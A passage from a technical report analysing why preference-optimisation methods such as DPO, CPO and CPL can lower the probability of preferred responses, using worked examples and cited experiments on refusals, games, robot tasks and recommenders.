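CPO's imitation term makes the preferred response much less likely to lose probability. That now happens only if the overlap exceeds $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ multiplied by $1 + 1/(\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_C))$, which is at least 11 when $\beta = 0.1$. In the steering example the overlap is four times $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$, so CPO raises the preferred action's probability to 0.346. But it does so by making $t$ negative, which also raises the rejected action's probability to 0.42. With $\beta = 1$ the multiplier starts at 3, and the preferred action's probability falls to 0.32 before training settles. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on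 the summaries, CPO consistently raised the probability of the preferred responses.

### Likelihood displacement in one-word answers

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They measure it by the average log-probability of the preferred responses over a whole dataset. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

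Other researchers had attributed the fall to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or tokens, or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether any of these was necessary for the fall. Each of their prompts contained a statement, and the model answered with a single token to show whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

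| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
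| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The variants differ only in capitalization or a leading space. Probability also fell similarly in models trained without SFT and when the IPO loss replaced the DPO loss.

The preferred token lost probability here even with a valid negative. "No" is a real mistake when the right answer is "Yes", yet the preferred token's probability fell, in one case almost to zero. That probability moved to other ways of writing "yes". When the rejected token meant much the same as the preferred one, as with an equal or near-duplicate negative, some of the probability moved to the opposite answer.

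A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $\mathbf{h}$. Each token has its own list, the unembedding $\mathbf{W}$, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. When the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ are one token each, training on the pair moves $\mathbf{h}$ in the direction $\mathbf{W}_{y_w} - \mathbf{W}_{y_l}$. Razin and colleagues prove that, among all other tokens, those whose unembeddings align best with this direction gain most.

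The steering example is the one-dimensional case, with $t$ as the hidden embedding and 1, 2 and 4 as the unembeddings. These numbers could be positions on a scale of agreement, with "Never" at 1, "No" at 2 and "Yes" at 4. "No" is a milder denial than "Never", so preferring it moves the policy towards agreement, and "Yes" gains most. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but subtracting one token's unembedding from the other's similarly cancels whatever they share, and what remains may have little to do with why anyone preferred the first token.

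If training changes only the unembeddings and leaves $\mathbf{h}$ fixed, each token again has its own independent logit for that prompt. Yuan and colleagues prove that the preferred token's probability then rises if the model initially spreads its probability evenly over some set of tokens.

### Training on refusals can reduce refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried a task closer to real use, teaching a chat model to refuse unsafe requests. They took two models that already refused most such requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and sampled two responses per prompt from each model before training it. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model determined which was preferred.

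For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The only purpose of the training was to make the models refuse, but after DPO the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on test prompts.

Both responses came from the policy itself, so the rejected ones were plausible. The problem was that most pairs compared two refusals, which made the negatives near-duplicates in substance even when the wording differed. Breaking these ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences among refusals were not the cause. Training only on pairs of two refusals reduced refusals, and so did training only on pairs of two harmful answers. On a separate dataset of responses from many models, labelled by people, DPO raised the probability of the preferred responses and refusals did not drop.

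### The CHES score

Razin and colleagues extended their analysis to longer responses and derived a score that ranks pairs by how much displacement they are likely to cause. They add up the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of a response. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums over the preferred and rejected responses, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

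This approximation has the same form as the condition for a fall, but uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients. In the exact result, each inner product has a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to one because most were positive in the models they examined.

A higher score predicts a larger drop in the preferred response's probability. To test this, every pair in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, was scored, and separate models were trained on groups of 512 pairs taken from five points of the ranking. For every model, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the size of the drop. Training on low-scoring groups made the preferred responses more probable. Neither the number of edits separating the two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the drop.

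CHES depends on the size of the responses' summed embeddings as well as their similarity. Two identical responses score zero. The score is positive only when the rejected response's summed embedding extends further in the direction of the preferred response's sum than that sum itself does. Longer responses have larger sums, so pairs with long rejected responses tend to score high. Razin and colleagues corrected for length before using the score to filter the refusal data.

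### Pairs that differ in a single token

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) described the fall in the preferred response's probability before it had a name, in *Smaug*, the paper that introduced a modified loss called DPO-Positive. They observed it in datasets where the two responses differ by only a few edits. Yuan and colleagues reworked the *Smaug* analysis token by token for two responses that are identical except for one token in the middle.

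To first order, a DPO step leaves the probabilities of the shared opening tokens unchanged, raises the probability of the preferred token where the responses differ, and lowers the probability of every token after that, even though those tokens are the same in both responses. Suppose the preferred action is "steer 10.0 degrees left" and the rejected one is "steer 10.1 degrees left", and the policy gives "degrees" a probability of 0.9 after "10.0" and 0.7 after "10.1". DPO raises the logit of "degrees" in the preferred response and lowers it in the rejected one. The size of each push is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.3. The two contexts are almost the same, so both pushes act on nearly the same parameters, and the probability of "degrees" falls overall. These decreases add up over the shared ending, so the total is larger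 when the ending is longer.

The result depends on *Smaug*'s assumption that the policy assigns the shared ending a higher probability after the preferred token than after the rejected one. If the opposite holds, the ending gains probability.

Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred answer gained probability when it was the single word "Positive" or "Negative". Its probability fell when "sentiment" was added after the label, and fell further with "sentiment based on my judgement". This pattern fits the theory, although the measured gradients did not meet the condition for a fall in the two longer formats. Yuan and colleagues suspect that their first-order approximation was too inaccurate for those formats.

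Near-duplicate negatives can therefore harm the policy as well as waste training time. Training on the engineer's noisy copies of the driver's steering could make the policy less sure of the rest of each command. But counting differing tokens is a poor way to find harmful pairs in ordinary data, since the count did not predict displacement in Razin and colleagues' tests.

### Pushing down a response the policy would never give

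Implausible negatives can also cause trouble in another way. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked how DPO changed the probabilities of many kinds of response, including rephrasings of the preferred and rejected responses. All of these responses became less likely, so they investigated which others had gained probability.

One proposed explanation is the squeezing effect. When training lowers a response's log-probability in a softmax policy, it lowers that response's logit and raises every other response's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable response gets the largest increase. Suppose a policy brakes with probability 0.6, coasts with 0.3 and accelerates with 0.1, and that a full turn into the barrier has almost no probability. One gradient step of size 1 that lowers the turn's log-probability changes these figures to 0.68,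 0.25 and 0.07. The turn had almost no probability to lose, so braking's gain came from coasting and accelerating, which the step did not target.

Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple classifier that the probability of the rejected option falls and that of the most probable other option rises. This squeezing effect tends to be stronger when the policy already concentrates on a few options and when the rejected option is very unlikely, though this is not guaranteed.

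At the fork, raising the preferred action exactly cancelled this lift to the other actions. That only happens when both responses share the same context. Longer responses have different contexts after the first token where they differ, and in the rejected response's context nothing offsets the lift to the most likely action.

In the DPO experiment, Ren and Sutherland also tracked the sequence formed by taking the model's most probable next token at each position of the preferred response. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, while those of the preferred and rejected responses both fell. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

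They then tested the explanation by running SFT on both responses in each pair before DPO, to make the rejected responses more plausible to the model. The probabilities of the other responses fell more slowly. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the baseline's in 69% of comparisons and Claude did in 60%, although both had slightly favoured the baseline before DPO began. This is better evidence for the account than the curves alone, since the change targeted the supposed cause. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, also supports the account. It traces squeezing to "easy negatives" whose push on the model the DPO loss fails to suppress fully.

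A full training run is more complicated than one step, as Ren and Sutherland acknowledge. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured at successive points in a DPO run whether the push against rejected responses moved the model towards its final answers. On prompts like the training data, they found no clear effect, and most of the movement came from the push towards preferred responses. On related prompts from another dataset, the push against rejected responses moved the model away from its final answers at first and towards them later. So the single-step account alone does not predict where a long run ends.

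### A mistake that appears in no pair

In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined how DPO affects responses outside the training data. They sampled 500 answers to 11 × 12 from a small Qwen model and built preference pairs from five correct and five incorrect answers, deliberately leaving out the model's most probable answer. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer.

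The preferred answers gained probability, so this was not displacement as defined above. The dataset had five valid negatives, but they did not include the model's most likely mistake, so no pair lowered its probability. In a separate run, the preferred response's probability rose slowly and then fell, so a short trial can miss displacement that appears later.

Jian and colleagues, who propose a two-level training scheme as a remedy, state a theorem that whenever a DPO step lowers the probability of the preferred response, the most probable response gains. This does not hold in general. A counterexample adds a fourth action to the one-parameter steering policy, with a logit that rises at rate 1. The starting probabilities are 0.45 for the new action, 0.40 for 4 degrees, 0.10 for 2 degrees and 0.05 for 1 degree. The average logit, weighted by probability, rises at a rate of 2.3. The logits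 of the preferred action and the new action rise more slowly than that, so both actions lose probability to 4 degrees, even though the new action is the most probable. High initial probability and the alignment that Razin and colleagues describe both help a response gain probability, but they can favor different responses.

### Too few comparisons with the best response

All these accounts explain what happens during gradient steps. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can worsen a policy even if training finds the exact minimum of the loss on unlimited, correctly generated preferences. This happens because the policy has too few parameters to represent the true rewards, a problem statisticians call misspecification.

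In one example, three responses have rewards of 3 (best), 2 (middle) and 1 (worst). The policy has one parameter $\theta$, and the logits are $-\theta$ for the best response, $\theta$ for the middle one and 0 for the worst. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. If nearly all comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, DPO fits them by raising $\theta$, which also lowers the probability of the best response. In the limit where all comparisons are of this kind, and with $\beta = 1$, the final probabilities are 0.67 for the middle response, 0.24 for the worst and 0.09 for the best. The average reward falls to 1.85.

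DPO has now reversed the ranking of the top two responses, although every label was correct. It would have moved $\theta$ in the right direction if all three comparisons had been equally common. If the two comparisons that involve the best response are equally common, the reversal begins once the third comparison is about 3.7 times as common as either.

The rejected response in these dominant pairs is a valid negative, but the data lack pairs in which the middle response loses to the best one, so a negative is missing here too. The engineer could create the same imbalance with thousands of pairs in which an adequate line through a bend beats a crash and almost none in which the fastest line beats the adequate one.

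Classic RLHF would not fail this way. If its reward model is accurate, the reinforcement-learning stage cannot lower the average reward, whatever the policy's limits. Gopalan and colleagues bring DPO closer to that behaviour with AuxDPO, which gives each response in each pair an extra adjustable number $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AuxDPO}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\sigma\big(\beta m_i + \delta_{w,i} - \delta_{l,i}\big) + \lambda\,\Big\lVert \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\delta_{w,i}\,g^{\text{ref}}_{w,i} + \delta_{l,i}\,g^{\text{ref}}_{l,i}\big)\Big\rVert^2.$$

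Here $m_i$ is the DPO margin of pair $i$, $n$ is the number of pairs, and $g^{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient of a response's log-probability at the reference policy. The extra numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent, and the penalty, with strength $\lambda$, stops them from also absorbing the part that should change the policy.

On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, Llama3.1-8B scored 25.4% before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO beat DPO in every comparison across three models, though IPO did better than both in one of them.

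The guarantee holds when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point. AuxDPO also still needs the data to include the missing comparisons. In the three-response example, if the best response appears in no pair, the loss does not determine $\theta$, because $\delta$ can fit the remaining comparisons at any value of $\theta$.

### When displacement does no harm

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls displacement a critical problem and links it to pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference. But DPO has improved many chat models, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often harmless in general instruction following.

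The preferred response can lose probability for good reasons. A request for a summary has many acceptable answers, and the preferred one in the dataset is only one of them. If its probability falls because the policy now favours other good summaries, the policy is no worse. The preferred response may also not be very good, only better than the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues note that when both responses come from a model still in training, it is unclear whether the preferred one should gain probability at all.

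A fall in the preferred response's probability matters when the policy ought to produce that response. Yuan and colleagues give as examples human solutions to mathematics and coding problems, and answers from a stronger model that a smaller one is meant to copy. The fall also matters when the responses that gain probability are wrong or dangerous, as in the refusal experiment.

The usual measure of success in DPO doesn't show whether the preferred response gained or lost probability. It counts how often the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is higher under the trained policy than under the reference policy. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that this ratio can improve while both responses lose probability. The steering policy would score 100% on this measure even while steering 4 degrees on most attempts.

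## Evidence from policies that act over many steps

The examples so far have involved one decision or one written answer. A policy that drives a lap makes hundreds of decisions, and each one affects the state it faces next. *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* notes that DPO treats an interaction as a bandit problem, in which a policy makes one choice and receives one result. A developer can still apply DPO to a whole trajectory by treating all its actions as one long response.

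### One label for twenty actions

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each state that follows. Training can't change the environment, so the gradient depends only on the policy's part:

$$\log \pi_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $T$ is its number of steps, and $a_t$ and $s_t$ are the action and state at step $t$. DPO pushes this sum down for a rejected trajectory, with the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, on every step.

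Suppose the engineer does obtain a failed attempt at a bend. It is 20 actions long, and its only mistake is braking too late at step 5. When she marks the attempt as rejected, training pushes down the probability of all 20 actions with equal weight, even though 19 of them were sound.

If the preferred attempt begins in the same position with the same four actions, those actions appear on both sides of the comparison and their gradients cancel. After step 5, the car in the rejected attempt is running wide, in positions that the preferred attempt never visits. The next 15 actions are a competent recovery, but training lowers their probability, and nothing in the preferred attempt directly offsets this. A policy trained on many such pairs may therefore learn to brake earlier but become worse at recovering when it does brake late.

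A lower loss doesn't show that the policy has corrected the mistake, either. Suppose the margin on this pair grows by 4, entirely because the rejected attempt has become less probable. The loss is the same whether late braking alone accounts for the change or all 20 actions each lose 0.2 in log-probability. In the first case, the probability of late braking falls by a factor of 55. In the second, it falls by only 18%, and so does the probability of each sound action.

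The push also fades sooner on long trajectories, because the margin adds up over steps. With $\beta = 0.1$, most of the push is gone by the time the margin reaches 22. Twenty rejected actions can produce that margin when each is only three times less likely than before, which may be too small a change to correct a mistake the policy makes often.

### How small losses compound

Suppose an attempt succeeds only if all 50 of its steps are correct, and the policy gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. Its chance of success is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. If preference training lowers the probability for each step to 0.97, the chance of success falls to 0.22, a loss of nearly two thirds. In a test of 100 separate decisions, the same change would produce about three errors instead of one, which is easy to mistake for noise.

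These figures assume that one error ruins the attempt. If the policy recovers from half of its errors, the two success rates are 0.78 and 0.47, so the damage is smaller but still large. If the policy stays at 0.99 per step but can no longer recover, its success rate falls from 0.78 to 0.61. Pairs that penalise recoveries could cause that drop even if the policy gets no worse on the states in the preferred attempts.

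In practice, errors aren't independent. When the car has drifted into unfamiliar positions, one error makes the next more likely, so the simple product can overestimate the chance of success.

### DPO and CPO in a gridworld and a race

*Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies* provides the most direct evidence that DPO and CPO can damage a policy that acts over many steps. It covers two tasks that require planning over many steps. In the gridworld task, a policy moves from square to square, and its positions and moves are represented as tokens. The other is a racing task with shared control, which normally means that a person and a program steer together.

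The study compares DPO and CPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores several sampled attempts against their group's average, and with a version of GRPO that adds a behaviour-cloning term. It has three findings:

- DPO and CPO risk making the policy worse when valid negatives are missing.
- They struggle to recover multi-modal behaviour, meaning several distinct ways of doing the task, from a pre-trained starting policy.
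- The behaviour-cloning term makes GRPO more robust in some multi-turn settings.

The abstract gives no figures and doesn't describe how the researchers built their pairs, so we can't tell from it which kind of negative was missing. The finding on multi-modal behaviour fits equal negatives best, since these nearly eliminated the second route at the fork, but implausible negatives also made that route much less likely.

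CPO's imitation term usually stops the preferred response from losing probability, so if CPO harmed these policies too, likelihood displacement is probably not the whole cause. Loss of the alternatives is a better candidate, since the imitation term can make that loss worse.

Another possible explanation has little to do with negatives. DPO and CPO usually learn offline from a fixed set of pairs, while GRPO samples new attempts from the current policy and scores them, so comparing them changes both the loss and the source of the data. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives this explanation some support. Its first experiment trained models with DPO and GRPO at four values of $\beta$ between 0 and 1, then measured how often the output had the required format on unfamiliar inputs. DPO failed badly on format when $\beta$ was low, but GRPO produced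 the right format every time, even with $\beta$ at 0.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* attributes this partly to how loosely DPO constrains outputs outside each pair, which happens with valid negatives too. The experiment varied the method and $\beta$, not the quality of the negatives, so it can't show how much each cause contributed to the damage in the racing task. One way to separate them would be to train a contrastive method offline on many-step tasks, using negatives that are known to be worse.

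### Robot tasks with real mistakes to compare

An earlier study, *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), comes close to that test. It trained simulated robot arms on comparisons between segments, which are short stretches of a trajectory.

Hejna and colleagues base their method, CPL, on the assumption that people prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one whose actions fall less far short of the best policy's. Many other methods assume that people prefer the segment with the higher total reward. Suppose a robot receives a reward only when it reaches a goal. Two segments that both stop short have the same total reward, zero, even if one moves towards the goal and the other away from it. Yet a person would prefer the first, which has less regret.

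They define the best policy as the one that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping some randomness in its actions. For that policy, an action's advantage, which is the negative of its regret, equals $\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The trained policy's own log-probabilities can therefore take the place of a reward model. Let

$$L^{+} = \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^{+} \mid s_t^{+}), \qquad L^{-} = \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^{-} \mid s_t^{-})$$

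be the sums over the preferred and rejected segments, where the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps slightly less weight. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\alpha\,(L^{+} - L^{-})\big)\big].$$

For two single actions in the same state with no discounting, this is CPO's comparison term with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. Hejna and colleagues also derive DPO as a special case for one-step segments that share a starting state. Their own segments can start in different states, so a good exit from one corner can be the positive example paired with a poor exit from another.

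The experiments used six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation. For each task, the researchers trained a policy until it succeeded about half the time, recorded 2,500 episodes of its behaviour, and sampled segments of 64 steps. They labelled pairs of segments using regret estimates from a separate expert trained to 100% success. The rejected segments therefore came from the policy's actual behaviour, and the labels reflected how good each segment was. Some random pairs may have been nearly tied, but most of the negatives should have been valid.

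With 20,000 segments and one comparison for every two segments, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. It did even better with 2,500 segments when the researchers compared every segment with every other. When they kept the number of segments at 5,000, adding comparisons helped on every task except one. Hejna and colleagues suggest that a dataset with more comparisons is more likely to contain informative pairs of positives and negatives.

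The CPL experiments also tested PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples from the current policy. PPO used 3.84 million extra steps of experience, which gave it between 4 and 25 times as much data as CPL, but it did not consistently outperform CPL. This counts against the idea that offline contrastive training must do worse than online methods on many-step tasks. However, PPO was very sensitive to the strength of its penalty for drift, so a better-tuned version might have outperformed CPL.

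Results with human labels were more mixed. On simulated walking and hopping tasks, the researchers had only 100 or 500 human preferences per dataset and trained a model on them to label more pairs. CPL scored 109.1 on one hopping dataset, against 88.6 for the better of two other methods, but 48.3 on one walking dataset, against 76.6 for the better of the two. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking labels, which came from one person applying rules planned in advance, didn't follow the regret model. If so, some rejected segments may have been worse by that person's rules without having more regret, although CPL's loss is based on the assumption that the labels measure regret.

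### Many policies with the same loss

CPL recovers the best policy if it has unlimited preferences that follow the regret model. With a finite dataset, many policies can reach the same minimum loss, and some favour actions that appear in no segment.

The argument treats the policy as a long list, $\log\pi$, with one entry for every combination of a state and an action. Each comparison $i$ then becomes a vector $x_i$ of the same length. An entry is $\gamma^t$ if that state and action occur at step $t$ of the preferred segment, $-\gamma^t$ if they occur at step $t$ of the rejected one, and 0 if they occur in neither. The contribution of the comparison to the loss is

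$$-\log \sigma\big(\alpha\, x_i^{\top} \log \pi\big).$$

The dataset therefore constrains the policy only through one number per comparison, $x_i^{\top}\log\pi$. Any change to the policy that preserves all of these numbers also preserves the loss. Such changes to $\log\pi$ form the null space of the matrix whose rows are the comparison vectors.

In a gridworld with 100 squares and four possible moves in each, a policy consists of 400 probabilities. The probabilities in each square must sum to one, which leaves 300 to determine. Each comparison supplies one label, and so adds at most one constraint, however many squares its segments cover. Fifty comparisons therefore leave at least 250 independent ways to change the policy without changing the loss.

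Hejna and colleagues give an example with a single state and three actions. The dataset compares only the first two actions, and judges prefer each of them equally often. The loss is lowest when those two actions are equally probable. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 meet this condition, and so do 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The second policy takes the third action 80% of the time, even though the dataset never compares it with the others. In a many-step task, that action leads to a new state for which the data may contain no comparisons.

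This gap differs from the four kinds of missing negative because the policy may move towards an action that no pair covers even when every rejected segment is a real and plausible mistake. Jian and colleagues' experiment on 11 × 12 had the same gap, since its pairs left out the model's most probable answer.

Their remedy in CPL is to give the rejected segment less influence. They multiply its sum by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

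$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}(\lambda)} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\alpha\,(L^{+} - \lambda L^{-})\big)\big].$$

Adding the same amount to $L^{+}$ and $L^{-}$ does not change the original loss. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the two additions do not cancel, so the loss falls when both segments become more probable. The table shows the result for the three-action example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$.

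| Probabilities of the three actions | CPL loss | CPL loss with $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 | 0.881 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.693 | 1.426 |

The original loss is the same for both policies, but the regularised loss is lower for the policy that keeps to actions in the data. Hejna and colleagues prove more generally that if two comparisons have equal CPL loss under a policy, the regularised loss is lower for the comparison whose segments are more probable under that policy.

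The regulariser has a simple relation to imitation, because

$$L^{+} - \lambda L^{-} = \lambda\,(L^{+} - L^{-}) + (1-\lambda)\,L^{+}.$$

It replaces part of the comparison with the log-probability of the preferred segment, much as CPO adds an imitation term. But this term is inside the sigmoid, so its gradient shrinks once the pair is well separated, while CPO's imitation term keeps its full weight.

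The same rearrangement shows that giving a negative less weight, as the regulariser does, reduces the damage from a false label but doesn't correct it. Suppose that left is preferred to right at the fork and both start at a probability of 0.45. Without the regulariser, the comparison raises left's logit and lowers right's, both at a rate of 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and the same overall weight, left's logit rises at a rate of 0.775 and right's falls at a rate of 0.725. The policy still moves away from the right-hand route, but about three quarters as fast.

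The experiments support the regulariser only weakly. It performed better than the alternatives that Hejna and colleagues tried, including an ordinary behaviour-cloning term. When they varied $\lambda$ on a drawer-opening task, CPL generally did well at every value, though they concluded that better tuning would have improved the result. The regulariser may matter more when the negatives are poor, but the MetaWorld results don't test that because most negatives in those data were valid.

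### Won and lost games

A program can tell who won a game, so failed attempts are easy to find. In *Playpen*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) used language-based games such as Taboo, where one player describes a word without using certain other words, and Wordle, where the player must find a five-letter word from clues. They trained on seven games and tested on new rounds of those games and on a set of unfamiliar ones.

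They first used SFT on about 7,000 transcripts of successful play by many different language models. From the resulting policy they started two versions of DPO:

- **Dialogue-level pairs.** The preferred side is a successful dialogue. The rejected side starts from the same prompt and the same round of the game but ends in a loss or in an abort, where play stops before the game is complete. There were 10,123 pairs.
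- **Turn-level pairs.** The two sides share the conversation up to some point and then differ in the next turn. The preferred turn comes from a successful dialogue. There were 87,626 pairs.

For GRPO, the policy played each round eight times, and the game's scoring rule supplied the reward. The score in the table below is the percentage of games the policy played validly multiplied by the average quality of those games, on a scale from 0 to 100.

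| Model and training | Familiar games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no further training | 19.4 | 24.6 |
| SFT | 40.1 | 22.5 |
| SFT, then DPO on dialogues | 32.3 | 19.5 |
| SFT, then DPO on turns | 33.3 | 21.0 |
| GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | 37.2 | 47.4 |
| SFT | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| SFT, then DPO on dialogues | 36.9 | 45.5 |
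| SFT, then DPO on turns | 38.7 | 50.7 |

DPO made the SFT policy worse in every comparison. In the larger model, it removed almost all of SFT's gain on familiar games, and with dialogue-level pairs the policy performed slightly worse than it had before SFT. Because of the cost, Horst and colleagues did not run GRPO on the larger model.

A lost game is worse than a won one, but a lost dialogue can still contain many good turns, and training on dialogue-level pairs penalises them all, as with the 20-step attempt. The transcripts also came from many models, so some negatives may be implausible because they contain mistakes the trained policy would never have made.

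Turn-level pairs avoid the first problem but can introduce equal negatives. Horst and colleagues assume that every turn in a successful dialogue is good, but acknowledge that this may be false, for example when a player has to correct an earlier turn. A turn in a failed dialogue may also be good. Two opening guesses in Wordle may be equally sensible even if one player goes on to win and the other loses. The turn-level policy scored higher than the dialogue-level one, by about 1 point with the small model and by 2 to 5 points with the large one, but it also had nearly nine times as many pairs, which may explain the difference.

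Horst and colleagues suggest that likelihood displacement may have caused the losses on new games, but they also mention overfitting, which would produce similar scores. The results on familiar games point to a problem with format in particular. After dialogue-level DPO, the large model played only 52% of these games validly, down from 82% after SFT, while the average quality of the valid games rose from 66 to 70. Quality may have risen only because the games it still completed were easier. Even so, most of the damage came from games that the policy no longer played validly, which resembles the format failures in the audio experiment.

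Another possible cause is the mix of games. Private-Shared, one of the seven, supplied 1,669 of the 7,079 SFT examples, more than any other game, but none of the DPO pairs. The score on familiar games still includes it, so part of the fall may have come from the policy partly forgetting that game's format during DPO training on the other six. The pairs also covered those six games very unevenly, with only 285 dialogue-level pairs from basic Wordle and 4,689 from Taboo.

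GRPO's advantage is also smaller than the new games alone suggest. It improved the untrained small model on both familiar and new games, and it was the only method that helped the small model on new games. But when training started from the SFT policy, GRPO lowered the score on familiar games by almost 16 points, from 40.1 to 24.3, while DPO lowered it by 7 to 8. GRPO used no fixed negatives, so invalid negatives can't be the only reason further training erodes what SFT taught. The results support using GRPO when a policy has to handle unfamiliar tasks, but not when it mainly needs to keep what it learned by imitation.

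### Items that a user never chose

Recommendation systems provide a clearer case of unreliable negatives. A sequential recommender uses a user's history to predict the next item they will choose. The history is the state, and the recommended item is the response. The history can be long, but the studies here score each recommendation separately, so they test the quality of the negatives but not how errors compound.

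The positive is the item that the user chose next. The negatives usually come from the thousands of items that she didn't choose. But she may never have been shown some of these, and she might have liked one of those films as much as the one she watched. That film would then be labeled a definite negative even though it is as good as the positive.

*Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared common ways of choosing the rejected item for DPO. One is to use a hard negative, an unchosen item that is hard for the model to distinguish from the right answer. Such an item is also the kind the user is most likely to have wanted. A fixed rule may select the same item on every pass through the data, so that training lowers its probability each time.

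Huang and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a random draw from a changing pool of the top $K$ candidates, and ranking improved consistently. On three datasets of Amazon products, the full method improved NDCG@5, a measure of how near the top of a list of five the right item appears, by up to 5.25%. If the pool holds ten items, a mislabelled item that stays in it is pushed down, on average, one tenth as often as it would be under a rule that selected it every time. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to making fewer of these mistaken pushes and partly to smoother training on negatives that are still informative.

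Random choice may also help simply because it exposes the model to a greater variety of negatives. The method also has an optional encoder change that adds capacity, so the 5.25% may not come from the choice of negatives alone. The finding that random draws beat fixed hard negatives is more relevant here than the 5.25%.

### When more negatives make the result worse

If one negative may be wrong, an obvious response is to use many and average over them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Position Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, tested a loss of this kind, called DMPO. For one positive and $k$ negatives $y_{l,1}, \dots, y_{l,k}$, it is

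$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_\theta(x,y_{l,i})\Big]\Big).$$

Earlier work had found that adding negatives helped at first. Hu and colleagues found that beyond a certain number, additional negatives made recommendations less accurate, even though the training loss kept falling.

They trace this to the imbalance between easy and difficult negatives. SFT had already taught the model to rank most unchosen items well below the right one. Only about 6% of negatives had a probability near or above the positive's, and this share rose to nearly 8% during DMPO training when it should have fallen. The easy majority were close to what this report calls implausible negatives.

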